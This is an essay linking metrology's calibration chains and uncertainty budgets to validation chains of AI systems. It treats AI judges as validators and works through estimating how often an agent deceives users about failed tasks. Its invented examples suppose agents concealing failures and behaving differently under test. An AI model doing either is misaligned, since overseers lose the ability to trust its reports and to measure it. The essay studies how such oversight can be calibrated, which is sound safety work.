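# Calibration chains and uncertainty budgets as a model for validating successive AI systems

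## Calibration chains in measurement and validation chains in AI

Metrology, the science of measurement, relies on calibration chains. A calibration chain is a series of comparisons that connects an everyday instrument, through increasingly accurate standards, to a primary reference, which is not calibrated against anything higher. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, and the laboratory that makes it records how much. Two people in different countries who measure the same object can then tell whether their readings differ by more than the recorded uncertainties would explain.

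Some plans for advanced AI also rely on a chain, to check whether each new system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. In a validation chain, people check the first system themselves, and each accepted system then helps them check its successor. The question is whether such a chain could work like a calibration chain, with a stated uncertainty for every link, a rule for combining the uncertainties, and periodic checks against a fixed reference.

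### From a laboratory balance to the kilogram

Suppose a technician weighs a sample and the balance shows 57.4180 grams. The measurand, the property the technician intends to measure, is the sample's mass. The number on the display is only an indication. A measurement result consists of a value for the measurand and an uncertainty, and to get that result from the indication, the technician has to know about the errors in this particular balance's readings.

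For that purpose, the laboratory keeps a working standard, a metal weight that its staff routinely use to calibrate and check balances. The term comes from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), the field's dictionary, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes on behalf of eight international organisations. JCGM (2012) defines a standard as the realization of a quantity with a stated value and a stated uncertainty. One of its examples is a one-kilogram standard with a standard uncertainty (uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion.

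The working standard took its value from the laboratory's reference standard, a better weight kept for calibrating other weights. The reference standard took its value from a national standard at an institute such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute ties the national standard to the definition of the kilogram, which since 2019 has been based on a fundamental constant instead of a metal cylinder near Paris.

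Calibration happens at every link and has two steps. First, someone compares the instrument's indications with the known values of standards. Then they use the comparison to work out how to convert any later indication into a result. JCGM notes that people often think the first step alone is calibration.

*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a preprint on how errors pass along a chain, works through the case of the balance. Assume that the balance has a constant offset *O* and a small random error that differs from one weighing to the next. The technician puts on a weight whose certificate gives the value *m*, and the balance shows *c*. If the certificate gives 100.0002 grams and the balance shows 100.0032, the offset is about 0.0030 grams, and the corrected value for the sample is 57.4150. Written out in full, with *x* for the indication and *M* for the true mass of the sample,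 the relation is

*M* = *x* − (*c* − *m*) − *e* + *r*₁ − *r*₂

Here *e* is the error in the certificate's value, *r*₁ the random error during calibration and *r*₂ the random error when the technician weighs the sample. The technician can compute *x* − (*c* − *m*) but knows only the likely sizes of the other three terms. The term *e* comes from the link above and contains the same kinds of error from the weighing that gave the standard its value, and so on up to the primary reference. According to the preprint, a traceability chain traces these leftover errors. This is also why JCGM says that uncertainty necessarily increases from each calibration to the next in a calibration hierarchy.

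If the technician instead weighs two samples on the same balance and subtracts one reading from the other, *e* and *r*₁ cancel because both readings share them. Even a large error in the standard therefore doesn't affect the difference. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* cautions that the cancellation is complete only because this simple model assumes the balance responds perfectly to added mass. By the same arithmetic, a badly calibrated AI validator could rank two candidate systems correctly while misjudging both.

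People often confuse calibration with adjustment and verification. Calibration does not alter the balance. Turning a screw until the display agrees with the certificate is adjustment, which JCGM, in *[VIM3] 3.11 adjustment of a measuring system*, describes as making an instrument give prescribed indications for given values. Calibration has to come before adjustment because it shows which way to turn the screw, and the instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. Verification supplies objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, for example that a shop scale errs by no more than the law allows. In the VIM, "validation" means verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended use. A laboratory might have a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water and still need to validate it for human serum.

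All of these operations have counterparts in AI. Measuring how often a validator errs is calibration. Accepting a new system because it passes is verification, and counts as validation only if passing is enough for the system's intended use. Retraining a validator on the cases it missed is adjustment, and error rates measured before the retraining no longer apply.

### Metrological traceability

At the end of this process the technician's result has a property called metrological traceability. In JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, a result has this property when "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference, and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. According to *Modelling Metrological Traceability*, the first edition of the VIM took its 1984 entry from one of several definitions considered in an early paper by Belanger, and the second edition added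 uncertainty in 1993. The wording quoted above is from the third edition. A draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, was put to a vote due to close on 14 July 2026.

Scientific definitions don't usually require documentation. According to the preprint, this one does so that other people can audit each stage of the chain. Under JCGM's notes to the entry, whoever specifies the reference must include the time at which it was used to establish the calibration hierarchy. If a result depends on several inputs, each should have its own chain, and the effort spent on each chain should be proportional to the input's contribution to the result. JCGM also warns that people use "traceability" alone to mean the recorded history of a sample or document. A complete log of which model checked which would provide traceability in that looser sense, but it might not include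 any uncertainties.

Two features of the concept are easy to miss, and both bear directly on AI.

One is that only results are traceable. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, are blunt about this: instruments, standards, laboratories and organisations cannot be traceable, and a calibration by NIST itself does not make the readings of an instrument so. Anyone who claims traceability has to document

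- a clearly defined property,
- the measuring system,
- the value and its uncertainty,
- the state of the reference at the time of the comparison, and
- a programme of checks on both the measuring system and the reference.

The provider of a result has to support the claim that it is traceable, and the user has to assess that claim. In AI, the claim could apply to a particular verdict about a named property of one version of a model, with its uncertainty attached, but not to a model as "traceably aligned" or to a company's safety team as "traceable". A later version would need a new result, much as NIST's calibration results apply only to the particular device at the time of the test.

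The other feature is in Note 5 of the VIM, where JCGM writes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose "or that there is an absence of mistakes". As Possolo and colleagues point out, the definition sets no limit on the size of the uncertainty, so a result can be traceable and still too uncertain to use. Metrologists deal with this by setting a target uncertainty in advance, based on what the result is for. The uncertainty covers the errors that remain when people follow the procedure properly. It does not cover mistakes such as a technician picking up the wrong weight, and in a validation chain it would not cover an engineer testing the wrong version of a model. So even if a validation chain were fully traceable, its verdicts might not be good enough to act on.

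### The validation chain

The AI chain starts with people examining a first system by methods they can follow themselves, such as reading its answers, setting it tasks with known solutions and looking for inputs that make it misbehave. If they accept it, they use it to help validate the second system. It might read far more transcripts than any team could, search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, or point out a flaw in an argument that a human reviewer would have missed. The validator at this link is then part human and part machine. Once the second system is accepted, it becomes part of the validator for the third.

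People propose validation chains for AI because they expect to become unable to check AI systems alone. Later systems may produce work that no human expert can judge, or more work than humans have time to check, even when they are competent to judge it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the 2023 announcement of OpenAI's Superalignment project, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, validate it, and then use it to align more capable systems step by step, but they did not state an uncertainty for any of the steps.

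The two chains have roughly corresponding parts. In AI validation, a reference case is a model or transcript that people already know to be faulty or sound. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a validator flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes.

| Weighing a sample | Validating an AI system |
|---|---|
| Measurand: the mass of the sample | A stated property of the new system, such as how often it deceives its users |
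| The balance | The validator |
| A weight with a certificate | A reference case |
| Calibrating the balance | Running the validator on reference cases to find its sensitivity and specificity |
| The corrected mass and its uncertainty | The verdict on the new system and its uncertainty |
| The definition of the kilogram | A way of judging that relies on no earlier AI system |

The correspondence is loose in at least three places. When a laboratory calibrates a weight, it learns the weight's mass, which is all the next link needs. An accepted AI system also serves in the next link, but the verdict "aligned" is not enough there, because a system can have good aims without being good at detecting deception in other systems, or the reverse. Each link therefore needs two results, one for the system's alignment and one for its accuracy as a validator.

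Another difference is that the best standards in a calibration chain are near the start, and those further down are usually cheaper and less accurate. In an AI validation chain, the most capable systems are furthest from the human starting point, so the weaker party has to judge the stronger at every link.

The two kinds of chain also exist for different reasons. Laboratories use intermediate standards largely because sending a working standard straight to the national institute every time would be slow and expensive, but a laboratory with enough time and money could do it. Proponents of the AI chain want one because they expect that validating later systems directly will stop being possible.

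### The proposal as six premises

The proposal is that a validation chain could produce a verdict on its newest system, with a total uncertainty that outsiders could compare with a target. Six conditions would have to hold for this to work.

1. There is a definable measurand. People can write down which property of which system a validation should determine, precisely enough that two competent validators would be looking for the same thing. "Aligned" by itself does not meet this standard. The property need not lie on a numerical scale, though. Possolo and colleagues accept qualitative measurands, such as the identity of the base at one position in a strand of DNA, and the draft fourth edition of the VIM has a new chapter on such properties, with entries for the uncertainty, calibration and traceability of examinations.

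2. People can measure each validator's error, even when it judges a system more capable than itself. A calibration holds under specified conditions. Error rates from reference cases that people can build and understand have to remain valid, or change in a predictable way, when the validator turns to a system that may be better at hiding its faults than any reference case.

3. The errors combine by a known rule. Metrologists have a formula for this, and an uncertainty budget, the table that lists every known source of uncertainty and how they combine, should include the correlations between them. Correlation is a real worry in AI, because successive generations from one developer may share training data and methods, and so may share blind spots.

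4. The stated uncertainties are believable. Some entries in a budget come from the statistics of repeated measurements (Type A evaluation), and the rest from other knowledge (Type B), for which JCGM allows sources as different as a calibration certificate and limits drawn from personal experience. The more a validation chain has to lean on Type B entries, the more depends on whether the experts who supply them know how little they know.

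5. Recalibration finds drift and lets people correct it. An instrument's indications can change over time while the thing it measures stays the same. Accreditation bodies accordingly count calibration intervals among the elements that confirm traceability. A validation chain would need an equivalent schedule, and reference cases that still reveal a change when the schedule calls for them.

6. A fixed reference exists, and people can apply it to the newest system. This premise pulls against the motive for the chain. If people had a reference that could judge the newest system directly and cheaply, they would not need the earlier generations as validators. If no reference can reach the newest system at all, the chain has nothing to return to. The proposal needs something in between, a way of judging that is too slow or costly for routine use but still possible now and then. Mass measurement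 is in that position. Whether alignment is, or could be, is perhaps the hardest question in the list.

Without a measurand or measurable errors, there is no uncertainty to state. If only the fourth premise fails, the result is a number that misleads people, which may be worse than having none. Whether a chain that starts out sound stays sound after many links depends on the fifth and sixth premises.

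The requirements for uncertainty budgets, recalibration and references come from metrology, where the VIM and NIST's guidance apply them to measurement results. The idea of using each generation of AI to align the next comes from AI research, and the Superalignment announcement is one example. None of these documents combines the two into the full proposal, though other work may do so. Metrologists have begun to take an interest in AI. In 2026, BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, reported that the JCGM working group responsible for the guide to measurement uncertainty had held a workshop on AI the previous November to work out what the group could contribute. Experts from national institutes gave four presentations there.

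## What an alignment validation would measure

The first premise of the proposal calls for a definable measurand. People could choose from at least four kinds.

The most direct measure is the rate at which a system shows one defined bad behaviour over a defined set of situations. An example is the share of failed tasks after which an AI agent misleads its user about the failure. Evaluators can estimate this rate by counting and calculate its uncertainty with ordinary statistics. But the rate covers only the behaviour and situations that evaluators thought to include. It also gives every instance the same weight, so a misleading message about a typo counts as much as one about a failed backup of hospital records.

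A developer deciding whether to release a system may want a simple yes-or-no verdict on the whole model. Metrologists reach such verdicts through conformity assessment, in which they measure a quantity and check whether it lies within permitted limits. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mercury in industrial water. A sample is classified as "conforming" or "non-conforming" by comparing its mercury concentration with a limit, and the verdict comes with a probability that the sample really conforms. Suppose a validator measures a deception rate of 0.8% with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, and the limit is 1%. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the true rate is below the limit is about 84%.

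A pass/fail result doesn't show how close a passing system came to failing, or which behaviour caused a failure. It also depends on a limit that someone has to choose. Specialists who separate cloud from clear ground in satellite images have often set their thresholds from experience. Bilson and colleagues count the choice of threshold as an extra source of uncertainty, which a standard conformity assessment ignores.

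An ordered grade, say from 1 to 5, keeps more information than a verdict, but it works only if people can put the systems in order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), an outline for a formal theory, describes what this requires for capability. If system A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. A single scale may not exist if A beats B at some tasks and loses at others. Alignment could easily have the same problem if one system seldom deceives users but often exceeds its permissions, and another does the reverse.

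Grades also give the order of results but not the distances between them. Suppose system A gets a 2 in each of three areas and system B gets 1, 1 and 3, where higher is better. A has the better average, 2 against about 1.7. But an equally good scale could use 10 in place of 3, which would raise B's average to 4 and leave A's at 2.

Expected harm is probably the closest of the four to what people care about. It is the sum of each harmful outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Perrier wants AI evaluations to feed into the quantitative risk analysis that engineers already use, which needs variables on scales with known properties. To calculate expected harm, evaluators would have to know how often each situation will come up in use, which depends on the customers as well as the model. They would also have to put very different harms on one scale. Even then, a certain loss of one life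 would have the same expected harm as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives.

Of these candidates, the rate is the natural one to start with, because a verdict requires a quantity to compare with a limit, and calculating expected harm requires rates as inputs. Validation therefore depends heavily on how well people can define a rate.

### One agent, many deception rates

Suppose an agent tries several times to repair a program, but the program still crashes, and the agent writes a closing message to its user. Engineers collect 1,000 such failures and read each message alongside the agent's work log. In only half of the cases could the user easily check the program. The table shows the rates that three reasonable definitions of deception might give. The figures are invented.

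| What counts as deceiving the user | User can check | User cannot check | All 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming success although the log records the failure | 0.4% | 2% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus leaving out a failure that the log records, so that the user assumes success | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Both of these, plus false claims of success where the log shows no sign that the agent detected the failure | 5% | 15% | 10% |

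The same agent can have a rate of 0.4% or 15%, depending on the definition. The broadest definition arguably includes honest mistakes, while the narrowest excludes carefully worded evasions.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of situations. Under the middle definition, it falls from 5% to 2.6% if nine users in ten can check the work, and rises to 7.4% if only one in ten can.

The measured rate of deception also depends on whether we divide by failures or by all tasks. If an agent fails at one task in five and deceives after 5% of its failures, it deceives in 1% of all tasks. A more capable successor might fail at only one task in twenty. If it deceived at the same rate after failures, its rate over all tasks would be 0.25%, and it would look four times as honest. This matters for a validation chain because people expect each system to be more capable than the last.

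Metrologists call the underlying problem definitional uncertainty. The second committee draft of the fourth edition of JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM, 2023) treats it as a lower limit on the uncertainty of any measurement, because a definition contains only limited detail. For example, uneven manufacturing makes a sheet of material thicker at some points than at others. Specifying where to measure will remove that variation from the result, but a better gauge will not.

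In the invented example, the 5% figure has a standard uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points from counting statistics. Testing a hundred times as many failed tasks would reduce that to 0.07. But if the specification defines the quantity only as "the rate at which the agent deceives users about failed tasks", then 1.2%, 5% and 10% are all correct answers, and more testing will not remove the differences between them.

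JCGM advises defining a measurand so that its definitional uncertainty is negligible beside the target uncertainty. A developer who needs to know whether a deception rate is below 1% would therefore have to specify a lot in advance:

- how to classify borderline messages, such as "the program is mostly working now"
- what evidence shows that the agent had detected the failure
- which tasks, tools and instructions the agent gets
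- how often each kind of user appears.

Even a careful definition of the measurand may not describe what a validator observes. JCGM distinguishes the quantity people intend to measure from the quantity the measuring system interacts with. For instance, connecting a voltmeter to a battery can lower the battery's voltage. Someone who knows the internal resistances of both can calculate what the voltage would have been without the meter. People usually want to know how an AI system behaves in real use, but a validator often observes it in a test. If the system behaves differently there, people need a way to estimate the difference, or they have to settle for a measurand that covers only behaviour in tests.

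### Counts and categories in metrology

A deception rate has no physical unit, and "aligned" is a category. Neither fact puts them beyond the reach of metrology.

Possolo and colleagues say that counting requires two standards. In their example, a technician finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white blood cells. One standard defines what a neutrophil is, much as a type specimen defines a species in zoology. Since neutrophils vary, this standard may have to be a diverse collection of images with descriptions of the identifying features. The other standard, used to assign the number, is the sequence of whole numbers, matched one by one to the cells. The technician could report 63 neutrophils, give or take 8, because in the usual statistical model for counts the standard uncertainty is the square root of the count.

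Counting deceptive messages is as easy as counting neutrophils, but setting the standard for what makes a message deceptive is hard. By analogy with the neutrophil standard, it could be a library of varied transcripts with agreed labels, together with written criteria for labelling new ones. The same library could supply the reference cases for calibrating a validator, in which case any vagueness in the labels would also affect the validator's measured sensitivity and specificity.

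Possolo and colleagues take a similar view of qualitative properties, which include categories and ordered grades. They say the values of these properties can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community accepts, though not to the International System of Units (SI). For Mohs hardness, the reference is a set of ten minerals, from talc to diamond. A specimen's hardness is determined by which of these minerals scratch it and which it scratches.

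The uncertainty need not be a number either. When NIST prepared a reference material from the plant *Ginkgo biloba*, it identified the species from DNA and expressed its confidence on a four-step scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the top step. A validation report could rate confidence in a verdict on a similar scale. Possolo and colleagues caution, however, that a classification is a measurement only if it includes a comparison with a standard and an evaluation of the uncertainty. By that definition, a safety team that calls a model "aligned" after only a discussion has not measured anything.

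The draft VIM is stricter and reserves "measurement" for quantities, among which it includes ordered grades. It uses "examination" for nominal properties, such as blood group, whose values can only be called the same or different. JCGM asked its member organisations whether to widen the term "measurement", but they had strong opinions on both sides and JCGM left its meaning unchanged. It did widen "metrology" to cover examinations, because most national institutes already carry them out.

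One of the draft's examples is a blood group result traceable to an international classification, with a risk of misclassification low enough for patient safety. The draft dates from July 2023, so the text that went to a vote in 2026 may differ. NIST and JCGM disagree mainly about vocabulary, and under either approach a yes-or-no verdict on a model could have a reference and a stated uncertainty.

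Bilson and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory propose that a machine-learning classifier express that uncertainty by giving a probability for every category instead of naming just one. Possolo and colleagues give an example of such a result for one position in a strand of DNA: adenine 93%, guanine 4%, cytosine 2% and thymine 1%.

People often want to reduce the list to a single number. Bilson and colleagues require that number to be zero when one category has all the probability, and largest when every category is equally likely. One common choice is normalised entropy,

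*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log_*K* *p*ₖ

where *K* is the number of categories and *p*ₖ the probability of category *k*. For the DNA example, *H* is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wilcox's variation ratio, which uses the same scale but depends only on the most probable category, gives 0.09. A validator that reported "uncertainty 0.1" would therefore have to name its statistic. Passing the whole list of probabilities to the next link would be safer.

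The same paper divides the uncertainty of a classification into five sources. For an AI validator that labels closing messages as honest or deceptive, they would be roughly these:

- errors in its training data, including wrong labels
- messages that fit both labels equally well
- the choice of one type of model over another
- imperfect fitting of that model's parameters
- errors in the new material it has to judge, such as an incomplete log.

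Messages that fit both labels are a particular problem for detecting deception, because a false claim of success may look exactly the same whether or not the agent had detected its failure. A validator that is given only the message cannot resolve such cases through better training and needs different inputs, such as the log.

An uncertainty budget should list these sources separately, which may be difficult for a large neural network. Bilson and colleagues applied their framework to two problems. To classify land cover from satellite data, they used a fairly simple statistical model that handles four of the five sources explicitly. To detect an irregular heartbeat from wearable sensors, they used a neural network and a method that captures uncertainty from the data and the model but does not separate the sources. An AI validator built on a language model would be more like the heartbeat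 detector.

### Precise numbers for the wrong thing

People can state an uncertainty for a count or a category once they have agreed on a definition. Critics of AI evaluation worry that the definition will miss what matters. They call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a tape measure can give the size of someone's head to the millimetre, but head size is a poor measure of intelligence.

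Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that many of the things people want to measure in AI are abstract and even contested. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems because their developers deliberately leave the range of uses open. The paper's example is misinformation, which it splits into parts. Evaluators can judge from the model's output whether a statement is true, but they have to study people to find out whether they believe it, and study the wider systems in which the model operates to find out how it spreads.

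A similar distinction applies to deception. The table above counts misleading messages, not how many users ended up with a false belief. A user who checked the program and saw it crash would not have been fooled for long. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, up to December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and AI interact.

Perrier compares the problem to psychology, where researchers infer traits such as extraversion from answers to many questions. A raw test score is only an indication, like the number on the balance's display, and a statistical model has to connect it to the trait. To treat the failed-task rate as a measure of general honesty, people would need evidence that systems with low rates also mislead users less about other things. That connection could break if a developer trained a system specifically to report failed tasks, because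 the rate might fall while other kinds of deception stayed just as common. Perrier sets out a programme for developing such statistical models but does not supply one for alignment.

The objection also has a political side. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, discuss documentary standards, the agreed procedures that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, rather than measurement standards such as weights. They argue that other industries agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the missing standards. There is little consensus about which evaluation suits which purpose, so companies can choose strategically among them. The scores look neutral but depend on decisions about whose safety counts and which harms matter.

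Abdu and Jacobs think that making evaluations more like standards would not solve the problem, because it would strengthen the authority of the tests while those decisions stayed hidden. The language of calibration could have the same effect. For example, a developer might report a deception rate of 0.40%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points, traceable to its own library of transcripts. That would sound more rigorous than a list of worrying incidents, even if the developer's definition of deception excluded most of the behaviour that worries people.

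### What a narrow measurand can support

Metrologists can reasonably reply that a measurand can be useful without capturing a whole concept. The draft VIM allows measurands defined by an accepted procedure. For example, laboratories measure the activity of the enzyme alanine transaminase in blood plasma by following a procedure from an international federation of clinical chemists, and they can compare their results only with others from the same procedure. Doctors treat a high value as one sign of liver damage, not as a complete measure of the liver's health.

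Developers, regulators and outside researchers could likewise agree on a procedure for measuring deception about failed tasks, with a definition, a library of labelled transcripts and a fixed mix of situations. Results could then be traceable to that shared reference, and another laboratory could check them. This would also partly answer Abdu and Jacobs's criticism that standards should precede evaluations, and that experts in the harms concerned, the people affected and representatives of the public interest should help set them. It is unclear whether all these groups could agree.

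I think the reply is sound only if we give up the claim that a validated system is "aligned". The premise holds for particular behaviours in particular situations, so a chain built on it could measure how often a named version of a system conceals failed tasks, but could not establish that the system is aligned. Adding more measurands would help, but someone would still have to argue that the list covers the faults that matter, and no calibration chain would support that argument. A fault that nobody had thought to define would add nothing to the stated uncertainty, however dangerous it was.

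The list would also have to change over time. Weidinger and colleagues describe how European regulators expanded the definition of a car's "crashworthiness" to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and how work on thermometers led to a better understanding of temperature itself. Such revisions are healthy, but they interrupt the comparison between generations in a validation chain. If people revise the definition of deception between the third system and the fourth, they can apply both versions to both systems and see how far the results differ. They cannot make this comparison for a fault that only the fourth system is capable of, because the old definition never covered it and the earlier systems could not have shown it.

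## Calibrating a single validator

Suppose people agree on a narrow measurand, the share of failed tasks after which an agent misleads its user. A validator reads the agent's closing messages from 10,000 failed tasks and flags 300 as deceptive. That 3% is only an indication. The validator has probably flagged some honest messages and passed some deceptive ones, and nobody can work out the true rate without knowing how often it makes each mistake.

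The proposal's second premise is that people can measure those mistakes even when the validator is weaker than the system it judges. Measuring them is easier when the validator is at least as capable as that system.

### From a flagged rate to a true rate

Calibrating a validator takes four steps, much like calibrating a balance:

1. assemble reference cases, some with the fault and some without it
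2. run the validator on them, with the same instructions and tools that it will have in use
3. work out its sensitivity (the share of faulty cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound cases it passes), with an interval for each
4. use both figures to correct the share of new cases that it flags.

The correction in the last step follows from where the flags come from. Some fall on deceptive messages, at a rate equal to the sensitivity. The rest are false alarms on honest messages, at a rate of one minus the specificity. If *θ* is the true rate of deception, then

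flagged rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, language models that grade or label other models' output.

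The table applies the formula to the 300 flagged messages. Specificity is 99% in every row.

| Sensitivity | True rate | Deceptive messages in 10,000 | Deceptive and flagged | Honest but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 204 | 202 | 98 |
| 60% | 3.4% | 339 | 203 | 97 |
| 10% | 22% | 2,222 | 222 | 78 |

The same 3% could come from an agent that deceives after 2% of its failures or from one that does so after more than 20%. A developer who has never measured the validator's sensitivity cannot tell these agents apart.

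Sensitivity and specificity have to stay separate, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in a single figure for net error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked recommended titles against a catalogue. It made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Such errors may not cancel in a set of cases with a different share of faults.

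### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the new cases and from both kinds of reference case. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for combining them. With *p* for the flagged rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the standard uncertainty *u* is approximately

*u*² = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

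where *n* is the number of new cases, *m*₀ the number of sound reference cases and *m*₁ the number of faulty ones.

Suppose the validator flagged 60 of 100 faulty reference cases and passed 990 of 1,000 sound ones. The 95% interval for its sensitivity alone runs from about 50% to 69%. The corrected rate is 3.4%, and its uncertainty budget has three entries:

| Source | Contribution, in percentage points |
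|---|---|
| Counting flags among 10,000 new messages | 0.29 |
| Specificity, from 1,000 sound reference cases | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 faulty reference cases | 0.28 |
| Combined (square root of the sum of squares) | 0.65 |

Running the validator on ten times as many new messages would take little effort, but it would reduce the total uncertainty only to about 0.59 points. Specificity contributes the largest entry because most messages are honest, so even a small error in the false-alarm rate affects thousands of them. With 100 sound reference cases instead of 1,000, the total uncertainty would be about 1.7 points, half the rate itself.

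The balance changes if the validator is poor. At a sensitivity of 10%, measured on the same number of cases, the corrected rate of 22% has a standard uncertainty of about 8 points, nearly all of it from the sensitivity estimate. So the best mix of reference cases depends on error rates that are unknown at the start. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, for example ten cases of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

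In a simulation with 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. A second test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, predicted how often each of six models would win. Over 100 random splits of the data, with a tenth of the human votes reserved for calibration, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

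If people can label cases themselves, they may not need to calibrate a judge. In the example above, they needed 1,100 labelled cases to reach an uncertainty of 0.65 points. Labelling 1,100 randomly chosen new messages from the agent would have reached 0.55 points without any validator. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven AI judges did better than using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini did do better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

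The formula also gives the minimum accuracy a judge needs to be worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the cases are faulty, and about 97% when only 3% are. These figures assume that the labelled cases are a random sample from the same mix. A better choice of cases would lower the thresholds.

A validation chain can reuse its reference cases, which spreads the work of labelling them over many systems. Alternatively, people can plant faults deliberately, so that they know which cases are faulty without having to detect the faults. Both methods depend on the validator making the same errors on the reference cases as on the new system.

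### When the correction fails

Too few reference cases can make the formula produce an impossible rate. If a validator flags 3% of new messages but a small set of reference cases suggests a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated true rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled titles and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A negative rate is visibly wrong, but the same amount of error in the other direction would produce a plausible rate that is too high.

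The labels can be biased. In the same work, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their answers towards it and made the judge look more accurate. Hiding the verdict is an easy precaution. Another is to use separate cases for adjusting and calibrating a validator, because it will do better on the cases it was tuned on than on new ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces a more general problem with poor validators to the denominator of the formula. Statisticians call this denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one that flags sound cases as often as faulty ones. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the flagged rate. In the example, the error grows by a factor of 1.7 at a sensitivity of 60% and by a factor of 11 at 10%.

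Low *J* is dangerous when people reuse a calibration. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two AI judges marked the answers, and Fiedler corrected their marks with a single calibration for both models. Gemma then appeared to be 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the results looked decisive even though they favored the wrong model. The uncorrected marks were also wrong, but by less.

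The cause was that both judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. One judge had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Both were especially bad at recognising Gemma's wrong answers. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as the Gemma model it judged, but the other was Mistral Large, so a shared family cannot be the whole explanation. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* also found no sign of favouritism in a judge from the same vendor as one of the four models it checked. The judge's net error was almost identical on that model and the other three.

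Fiedler's result limits the comparison with weighing two samples on one balance, where the shared error cancels. A validator's errors depend partly on which system it is judging, and that part does not cancel. Finding similar *J* values for both models did not guarantee that a shared calibration was safe. On mathematics questions, the difference between the judges' *J* values for the two models was small enough to be chance, and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared calibration still gave Qwen a confident but false advantage.

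A high level of agreement with people can be just as misleading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example using 860 essays by students learning English. Six AI judges scored the essays, and their average score had what is conventionally called "substantial" agreement with trained human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between four essay topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another slightly too low. An overall agreement score can't reveal such differences because it averages over them.

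Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the cases the judge scored, then use the judge's average error on that sample to correct its average score over all cases. This avoids assuming that errors measured on other cases apply to these. With 30 human labels for each topic, the corrected *p*-value was 0.31, so the false finding was no longer statistically significant. Fiedler found that a version of this method also got the direction right in the biology comparison, but overestimated Gemma's advantage by about a factor of three.

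*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also favours such methods in the longer run, because they gave more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no judgements, as Fiedler reports. But they need trustworthy labels for a random sample of the new system's own output. People who can produce those labels can already judge the new system directly, at least on a sample. Otherwise, they have to use Rogan-Gladen with older reference cases and assume that the validator's error rates are the same on the new system. In a validation chain, people would probably have to rely on that assumption sooner or later.

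### Audits of models with planted faults

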